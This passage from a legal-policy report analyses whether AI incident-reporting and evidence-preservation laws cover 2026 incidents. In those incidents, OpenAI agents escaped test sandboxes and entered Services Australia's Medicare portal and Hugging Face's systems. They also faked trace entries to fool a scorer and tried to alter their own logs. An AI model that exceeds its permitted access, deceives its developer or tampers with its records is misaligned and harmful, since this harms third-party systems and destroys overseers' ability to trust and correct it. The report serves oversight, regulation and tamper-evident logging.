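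None of the main laws on AI incident reporting seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone about it. The same is probably true of the 20 September incident, in which an agent used an outside chatbot. The July intrusion into Hugging Face's systems is a closer case.

### Detection and notice in the Medicare case

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

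OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach by the Californian date or 83 by the Australian one. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice what its agent had done, and at least 29 more to tell the Australians.

A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay, because a company can't report something it hasn't found. The first depends on how closely the company watches its agents. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

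OpenAI chose the second delay because, Kwon said, it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He called the company's response "not good enough" and said it had learned to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short notice in August saying that an agent had probably entered the portal, and the agency could have begun checking its own logs while OpenAI worked out the rest.

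The email also sat unread for almost 36 hours in an Australian inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. A law that names one office to receive reports and requires it to read them promptly would avoid some of this delay.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

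California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and covers only "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
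- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

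The enacted text therefore requires death or bodily injury before a loss of control becomes reportable. OpenAI lost control of agents in all three events, but nobody was hurt. If an escaped agent destroyed $900 million of servers without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it as either a loss of control or a catastrophe.

It is hard to say that a catastrophic risk materialised in the July intrusion, because the definition requires a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the harm was one company's repair costs. Someone could still argue that such a risk materialised on a small scale, since agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which appear in the definition. The Legislature also directed courts to construe the law liberally, which supports that argument.

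The law does not exempt unreleased models. A model counts as a frontier model because of the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law therefore covers internal testing, but developers don't have to report most of what can go wrong in a test.

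According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the reporting rule is meant to ensure that "severe or high-risk events are tracked and addressed in a timely ...". A swarm of agents breaking into another company seems to be a high-risk event in the ordinary sense, but the first three definitions apply only once a severe outcome has occurred.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The fourth definition provides the best basis for treating the July intrusion as reportable because it does not require injury. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings on how the agents behaved.

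Those findings included faked entries in at least 96 traces and the conclusion that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how to fool the test's scorer. Faking entries and trying to fool the scorer are both fairly clearly deceptive techniques, and OpenAI was the party deceived.

It is harder to show that the agents were trying to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI says the tampering did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors read, though an attempt at subversion might be enough even if it failed. OpenAI could also argue that a scorer measures a model's performance and doesn't control it. The faked entries are better evidence of attempted subversion than the scorer.

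The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", such as a test that invites a model to lie to its developer to see whether it will. The exclusion probably doesn't apply to ExploitGym, which measured how well agents could attack software. OpenAI did not design it to find out whether the agents would falsify their own records. In early coverage, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is a broader reading than the wording supports.

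The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack on a real company, and some had tampered with their own records. An agency could reasonably conclude that the same behaviour, aimed at a hospital network or a power company, might cause damage on the scale the law describes. OpenAI could reply that the agents targeted a test's scorer and never approached anything whose failure would kill people.

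OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not reporting the incident in July, but that argument weakened once the faked entries were discovered. If those entries made the incident reportable, the 15-day reporting period would arguably run from the date OpenAI learned of them.

### New York's faster clock

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. An encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists four kinds of reportable incident that match California's, and as in California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

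The laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident, which is within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The reports can be brief. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

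Reports go to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the law covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, so it can still apply to a developer headquartered in California. On 17 November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators first passed a version that allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and only large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined. At the time of the October hearing, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old runs for misbehaviour, so California's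 maximum fine for failing to report an incident would cover about two days of that review.

The public won't see the reports in either state. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York exempts these reports from its public records law, as California does. California's emergency office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027.

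### The European Union's serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

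- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Much less damage qualifies than in California. There is no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage, and harm to property alone can be enough.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Developers that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories then send updates until they have resolved the incident, and submit a final report afterward. The Code is voluntary,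 but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets Article 55 in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The cybersecurity deadline is the part of the Act most relevant to escaped agents because it explicitly covers cyberattacks. But the Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the EU market. The Commission's spokesman has said the Act does cover testing when a loss of control affects the internal market, but no court has confirmed that reading.

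The laws compare as follows:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
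| Can the public request it? | No | No | Generally not, because of confidentiality rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum European fine of €600 million, which is a much stronger reason to report a doubtful case than anything in the American laws.

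### The three events under each law

The next table assumes that the RAISE Act was already in force in 2026 and that the models met each law's computing threshold. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, an agent in the September episode left its environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot.

| Event | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | No: no injury, and no known deception of OpenAI | No, for the same reasons | Probably not: the model was unreleased |
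| Hugging Face, July | Arguable as deception; the state says no | Arguable as deception | Arguable if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | Probably not: no injury and no clear increase in catastrophic risk | Probably not, for the same reasons | Probably not: a model in training, and no known serious harm |

California's exclusion for evaluations doesn't cover the September episode, because the agent was in a training run. But getting around a restriction isn't the same as deceiving the people who imposed it, and nothing published suggests that a conversation with a chatbot increased the risk of a catastrophe.

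Whether European law required OpenAI to report the July incident depends on which model is at issue. The research model that did most of the attacking was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI's first account distinguished it from a "pre-release" model, which suggests that it was already public. OpenAI could argue, as it could under the product liability directive, that the version under test was a different product from the public one. In any case, the Commission couldn't yet impose fines under Article 55 in July.

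If instead all three laws had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the Code's on 17 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three, by 14 to 26 days. Even New York's deadline would have fallen 57 days after the breach, and nearly all of that time would have passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed it.

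Several other incidents would have fallen outside the same definitions. No one was injured in the breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google, or in a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents took over a German website. Reuters linked the May incident to OpenAI, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover it.

### Amendments and federal rules

California passed two more AI laws in September 2026, but neither changed what developers must report. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of auditors. An auditor reading a developer's records might find an escape that the developer had no duty to report. A similar law in Illinois, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will go further by requiring independent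 compliance audits.

Audits would address a common criticism of SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state would have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips" and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies were complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying. If an agency receives no reports, it can't tell whether there were no incidents or companies failed to report them.

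No federal law requires developers to report escaped agents. In 2022 Congress directed the federal cybersecurity agency to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the victim. State data breach laws also require the hacked company to notify the people whose data it lost. Neither kind of law helps a victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion or applies to the company whose agent carried it out.

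The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws relies on lawsuits and on withholding federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it, or a court would have to find a conflict with existing federal law or the Constitution. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of agreement among the states, whose bills share a core of published safety frameworks.

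SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. Developers could then follow the federal standard instead, so one report could satisfy both governments. Congress could still impose a weaker standard by overriding state law.

### The case for compulsory reports

Victims need to be told about incidents they may not detect themselves. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them, and Services Australia might never have discovered the agent's visit to its portal. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The number that already knew is not public, but the voluntary system clearly left some without prompt notice.

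A report to a government agency doesn't by itself warn a victim, however, so a duty to notify victims has to be written into the law separately. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to notify the organisation whose systems an agent entered. It lets the emergency office or the attorney general pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't list private companies or foreign governments. Even a report filed on time in California might not have reached the Australian government.

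Reports would also help developers learn from one another. The test breaches at four developers came from the same problem at the evaluator Irregular, and the companies announced them weeks apart. An agency that had received a report from Anthropic in late July could have asked all of Irregular's other clients to check their logs that week. Google didn't confirm its three breaches until September. The benefit has limits, because Anthropic didn't discover the April breach until July.

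An agency with reports from every developer could also count incidents across the industry. KQED observed in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knew how often models in development had escaped at companies that kept quiet about it. OpenAI had described 80 losses of control to California's attorney general by November but had made only 27 of them public. With comparable figures from several companies, an agency could see whether escapes were becoming more common, which set-ups were dangerous, and whether one developer was doing much worse than its rivals. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) partly supports this argument. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws and says that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

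Reporting would also affect later lawsuits. A dated report shows what a developer knew about a danger and when, and published totals would make it easier to argue that the next escape was foreseeable, as the companies' own announcements already do. California exempts the reports from public records requests, but a claimant could probably still demand the developer's own copy through discovery.

### The case against

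Critics worry that a low threshold would flood the agency with trivial reports, since agents often attempt forbidden actions in testing and most attempts fail. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The worry about too many reports is reasonable. OpenAI and its competitors were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases of all kinds by the autumn. If developers filed 30,000 reports a year and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 15,000 hours, or about eight full-time staff. California could afford that, but half an hour is far too little time to understand an incident whose traces run to millions of tokens. Serious reports might sit unread, as OpenAI's email did in Canberra. That risk is a good reason to sort incidents by seriousness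 before they reach the agency, but not to exclude every incident without an injury.

Reports can also reveal weaknesses before anyone has repaired them. After OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw in the portal. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A law requiring public notice within 72 hours could have led other attackers to look for the same flaw.

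Confidential reports mostly solve that problem, which is the reason the California Legislature gave for keeping them from the public. But the agency then holds a collection of reports on unrepaired weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. It should therefore collect only what it needs to judge the danger, and leave the technical details of an attack with the developer and the victim until it has a reason to request them.

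A developer's lawyers may object that reporting amounts to a confession. A company that reports an intrusion gives evidence to anyone who later sues it, and in California the attorney general can pass these reports on and would also bring any case. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so a state can compel them to report, but it can't easily stop them from reading a vague definition in their own favour. A developer that believes a report will be used against it will find reasons why the model's deception didn't "materially" increase the risk. Aviation regulators have tried to reduce this fear by giving some legal protection to people who report.

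A company can also avoid reporting by not looking for incidents, much as it might avoid liability under section 502. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Any law whose deadline runs from discovery needs a separate duty to monitor.

Cost is the weakest objection, at least for large developers. Most of the expense is in finding incidents, and filling in the four items on a Californian form costs very little by comparison. OpenAI has been using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of $500,000 a day, or more than $180 million a year. Much of this work is reviewing runs that it could have monitored as they happened. The burden would be greater for a small company that has to report to three states and the EU under different definitions, which is an argument for a common form.

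### A better definition

A reporting law would fit these events better if the duty to report depended on what the agent did and where. The clearest trigger is an agent acting on a computer system without permission from the system's owner. An agency could check this without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and all three 2026 events would at least need to be checked against it. The owner's permission matters because a tester may deliberately give an agent internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute did so with Mythos 5, and the software developers who then received phishing emails had not agreed to take part.

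California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously other than at a user's request, or if the developer's controls failed critically, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm. This requirement would have applied even if no one had been injured. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the July intrusion. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed that the intrusion "demonstrably" increased the risk. The bill is less likely to have covered the Medicare breach, which was small and which Kwon described as "not super-sophisticated".

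Wiener also wrote SB 53. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

Near misses should be reportable too, but under looser rules than intrusions. One workable arrangement has three levels. If an agent entered somebody else's system, the developer would notify the owner and the agency within 72 hours, even if it knew little more than that. If an agent reached an outside network, or disabled the monitoring meant to restrain it, without entering anyone's system, the developer would have 15 days. For attempts that the containment stopped, the developer would report only quarterly totals, along with the number of runs. Large developers in California already send summaries of their internal risk assessments about once a quarter.

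Under this arrangement, the Medicare breach and the July intrusion would fall into the top level. The September episode would probably fall into the second, unless the agent gained access without the chatbot owner's permission, because people use outside chatbots with permission every day. The number of runs matters because 20 stopped attempts in 1,000 runs are far more worrying than 20 in ten million.

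The definition should cover unreleased models and every stage of training and testing. An exclusion for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour is reasonable while the behaviour stays inside the test, but it should end as soon as the behaviour affects an outsider. Evaluators also need their own duty to report. Irregular ran the environments in which several of the breaches occurred, but SB 53 places the reporting duty on the company that trained the model. An evaluator may report as a member of the public, but the state is not required to review the report.

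On 22 August OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though apparently not in this respect. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security and expose confidential information, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity measures throughout development, especially against models that try to get around internal controls.

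Diario TI cautions against calling this a reversal. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to warn about the cost of conflicting state rules, but the letter didn't name SB 53. OpenAI's leaders had openly opposed the earlier SB 1047.

The monitoring duty would be valuable because it addresses the longer of the two delays in the Medicare case and would stop a developer from avoiding the reporting rule by not looking for incidents. But it alone would not change the definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer could detect an intrusion within minutes and still have no duty to tell the state. Kwon went further in Sydney, saying OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. The Australian government is considering such a rule and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

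A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The annual review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to initiate any change to that definition themselves.

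## The demand to preserve OpenAI's records, and which records matter

On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman telling the company to keep its records. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the group and published the letter (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The other signers included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Alabama. Bird also accused OpenAI of playing down the breach and giving the public vague answers (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

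The letter lists 11 classes of material. They cover the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model, any earlier intrusions by its agents, the safety rules for its tests, and any complaints about those rules. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face penalties for spoliation if it failed to keep this material. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish employees for protected whistleblowing, and asked it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it did so safely.

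OpenAI could lawfully refuse to stop the tests, because the letter was not a court order. The preservation demand had more force because the law already required OpenAI to keep relevant records once it expected a lawsuit or investigation, and after 3 August it could hardly deny that it expected one.

Much of the letter relies on press reports. It repeats a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. If the notes exist, their dates could show what OpenAI had a chance to learn before July, so the states asked the company to keep them and any record of how staff responded.

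### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence that a court can enforce. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), dated 20 August, gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer 16 requests. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced it on 24 August as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

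Alabama asked for the names of everyone involved in the test, a detailed description of its safety measures, and all documents about the intrusion. It also asked for evidence of the harm to anyone affected and documents on any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents.

The instructions on missing documents may be as useful as the requests. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. Someone at the company must also swear that the search was complete and that nobody has concealed or altered anything. An investigator who receives no traces from June would at least learn whether OpenAI had deleted them or never made them.

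Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Investigators need those names to find witnesses, but the request makes the company compile a list of its internal critics, which fits awkwardly with the states' concern for whistleblowers. Letting employees contact the state directly would be less risky for them.

The subpoena's format suits office documents better than agent records. Records other than spreadsheets and databases must generally be produced as page images with searchable text, with at most 1,000 images per folder. If each of the roughly 1,300 traces that METR and Redwood Research received were a million tokens long, the set would fill about two million pages in 2,000 folders. Alabama can agree to another format, and it should prefer the original files because software can sort and check them far more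 easily.

Scripps News reported that OpenAI had told CNN it would give the authorities a technical report after finishing its review. OpenAI published that report two days later. But on 16 September, Katherine Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel, said that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*). That was only two days after the deadline, and large document productions often arrive in stages.

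### When the duty to preserve begins

A company's duty to preserve records can begin before it receives a letter demanding that it do so. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a trader accused her bank of discrimination. A federal judge in New York held that the bank should have started keeping relevant emails in April 2001, four months before she filed a complaint, because her colleagues already expected her to sue. Once the duty begins, a company must suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records, which lawyers call a litigation hold. The same test for when the duty begins applies to AI records, according to *Every Prompt Leaves A Record* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Katten.

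OpenAI's duty to preserve records of the July intrusion therefore probably began by 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files. By then the company knew that its agents had broken into another business, and Hugging Face had announced four days earlier that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, even if the investigation has not started.

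It is much harder to argue that the duty began with the internal alerts of 27 June and 5 July, when OpenAI knew of no outside victim. If OpenAI had deleted its traces and alert logs after 14 days, the records of 27 June would have disappeared on 11 July and those of 5 July on 19 July, one day before it found the connection. A claimant would have lost much of the evidence that OpenAI had been warned, yet OpenAI would probably have broken no preservation duty. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI deleted the records.

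The attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI, although other companies held useful records. The agents had directed the attack from a sandbox at another cloud provider, whose network logs could help establish what the agents did. A company that doesn't expect to be part of a lawsuit generally has no duty to keep evidence for other people until it receives a subpoena, and by then it may have deleted the records on its regular schedule.

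### What Rule 37(e) does about lost records

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the federal rule on lost electronic records, under which the severest penalties require proof of intent. The table applies it to a developer that learned of an intrusion on 20 July:

| What happened to the traces | What a federal judge could do under the rule |
|---|---|
| A routine schedule deleted them on 10 July | Nothing, because the developer did not yet expect a lawsuit |
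| The same schedule deleted them on 10 August because nobody had switched it off | Order what is needed to cure the harm to the claimant, for example by letting the jury hear about the loss |
| The schedule deleted them on 10 August, but the evaluator has a full copy | Nothing, because the claimant can get the copy |
| A manager deleted them on 10 August to keep them from the claimant | Tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, or enter judgment against the developer |
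| The testing software never recorded them | Nothing, because the developer had no record to lose |

It matters a great deal whether OpenAI deleted the traces deliberately or just forgot to turn off a deletion schedule, and the claimant may have trouble proving which happened. An internal message about getting rid of the traces would be strong evidence of intent, as would a pattern in which only the damaging traces had disappeared. Harm is also difficult to show, because the claimant can't read the lost traces to see what they would have proved. Judges have some discretion over which side has the burden of proof on harm.

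The rule's drafters didn't have in mind an AI agent that erases its own logs to hide what it did. The intent has to be the party's own, and an agent is not a party or even a person. So a judge would probably ask only whether the developer took reasonable steps to protect the logs. After the events of 2026, letting agents alter their own logs would be hard to call reasonable.

LASST and California's attorney general filed their two San Francisco lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion in state court, so federal Rule 37(e) doesn't apply. California limits penalties for records lost through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. But in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), which concerned a school's lost surveillance video, an appeals court held that this protection ends once a lawsuit is probable or likely. The protection would therefore not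 cover OpenAI if its ordinary deletion schedule had destroyed relevant traces after 20 July.

### No general duty to make or keep a trace

Neither the federal rule nor California's version requires a developer to create a trace, or to keep one before it expects a dispute. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to keep unredacted versions of certain safety documents for five years, but those are not records of individual runs. A developer could run a hacking agent without recording it, and the lack of a record would not itself be spoliation. A jury might consider the decision not to record careless, but the claimant would first have to discover that the run happened.

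The Medicare breach shows why records from before a dispute matter. The agent entered the Australian portal on 18 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. If OpenAI had deleted its traces after 30 days, the trace of this breach would have disappeared on 18 July, and the company might never have found the breach. Outsiders can't always fill such a gap. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that researchers at Transluce found further suspicious activity involving American government systems but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

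The EU's AI Act goes further than American law by requiring logs before anyone expects a dispute. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months would have been long enough for OpenAI to find the Medicare breach and for Anthropic to find in July what Claude had done in April.

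But these articles would not have covered either company's tests, because they apply only to high-risk systems and the Act generally excludes testing before a system reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, which refers to tests that a provider deliberately conducts outside the laboratory. A lawyer could argue that an agent's escape turns a private test into a real-world one, but that would strain the definition.

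The logging duty has not begun, even for the systems it covers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. A log of when the system started and stopped is little help in establishing what it did in between.

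Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models agree to keep the documentation they gather on a serious incident for at least five years. Five years is sensible, but the commitment helps only if the developer notices the incident while it still has the traces.

### What an investigator needs

Neither the 15 states nor Alabama mentioned traces or network logs by name. They asked for all materials on particular subjects, which is broad enough to include them. An engineer deciding which automatic deletions to switch off would find a list of record types more useful:

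| Record | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The commands the agent ran, and what came back | Developer or evaluator |
| Reasoning text | What the agent was trying to do, and whether it recognised a real target | Developer |
| Instructions | Which limits the agent received, and whether they were accurate | Developer and evaluator |
| Tool permissions | What the agent was able to reach | Developer or evaluator |
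| Model version | Which model ran, and how the developer had trained it | Developer |
| Network logs | Which outside systems the agent contacted | Developer, cloud provider and victim |
| Alerts | When a warning arrived, and who opened it | Developer or evaluator |
| Human decisions | Who let a run continue, and what they knew | Developer and evaluator |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain why a trace alone is often not enough to explain an incident. They divide the causes into how the developer built the agent, the conditions in which it worked, and its errors in understanding or carrying out its task. In one of their examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. The trace would list the changes, but an investigator would also need a record of the agent's permissions to find out why it could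 make them.

An agent's instructions can change the explanation for what it did. In its tests, Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. An investigator who had Claude's commands but not the prompt might conclude that Claude knew from the start that it was attacking real companies, when the commands seem to have resulted partly from that false statement.

Investigators should treat the reasoning text with more caution. It is often the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and some of the models then hid their misbehaviour. To judge how far to trust this text, an investigator needs the training records, because the trace does not show whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning.

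Training records can also matter when the developer is unsure what caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. The company later said that several changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, might have combined to cause the problem. A record that gave only the model's public name would not be enough to investigate that possibility.

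Records of human decisions are probably the easiest to lose, because staff may make those decisions by phone or in a chat that soon expires. A short entry on the 7 July restart, listing who approved it, the known problems and the checks already made, would have filled a gap in both published reports. It would have taken perhaps ten minutes to write.

Zhao's paper also helps to explain how complete the records need to be. Suppose a developer claims that someone watched every test run in July. One reliable record of an unwatched run disproves the claim, even if the other records are missing. To support the claim, the developer needs a complete list of runs and evidence that someone watched each one. A careful developer therefore needs nearly all the evidence to show that it was careful, even though a claimant can sometimes win with a small part of it.

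### Why an agent must not write its own log

A record is useful only if an investigator can tell whether anyone has changed it. The usual way to make changes detectable is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and it changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each log entry's hash depends partly on the hash of the entry before it.

A toy version shows how this works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the new entry, and keep the last two digits. If the first four entries in the log are the numbers 14, 52, 31 and 70, the chain is:

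| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 × 0 + 14 = 14 | 14 |
| 52 | 3 × 14 + 52 = 94 | 94 |
| 31 | 3 × 94 + 31 = 313 | 13 |
| 70 | 3 × 13 + 70 = 109 | 09 |

Suppose someone deletes the entry 31. An investigator who recalculates the chain gets 3 × 94 + 70 = 352 for the last entry, which gives a fingerprint of 52. The log has 09, so something is missing. Real systems use hashes of up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to forge an entry that matches one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which each entry also has a sequence number and the checking program reports the first break it finds.

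A culprit who controls the whole log can delete 31 and change the last fingerprint from 09 to 52, and the shortened log will pass the check. To catch this, somebody else must hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. A developer could send one to a regulator or auditor every hour, which would make changes to anything older than an hour detectable. Each real fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a year of them would take up about 280 kilobytes.

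This technique is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained timestamps to Haber and Stornetta, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method that protects entries written before an intruder takes over a machine. *AUDITA* (2026) notes that engineers have drafted an internet standard for chained agent records, explicitly linked to Article 12 of the AI Act.

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was logged, or reveal an action that nobody recorded. It would have kept the entries the agents faked in July intact. Zhao cites a test in which a hash-chained log that a system kept of itself caught none of 28 planted faults, while an outside log caught all 28.

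OpenAI has acknowledged that its models sometimes tried, without success, to alter their own activity logs, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). An agent therefore must not be able to write to its own log, and at least one record should come from a system that it can't control. A network gateway that all traffic has to pass through can record each connection regardless of what the agent reports. An investigator can then compare the gateway's record with the agent's log and look for connections that appear in only one.

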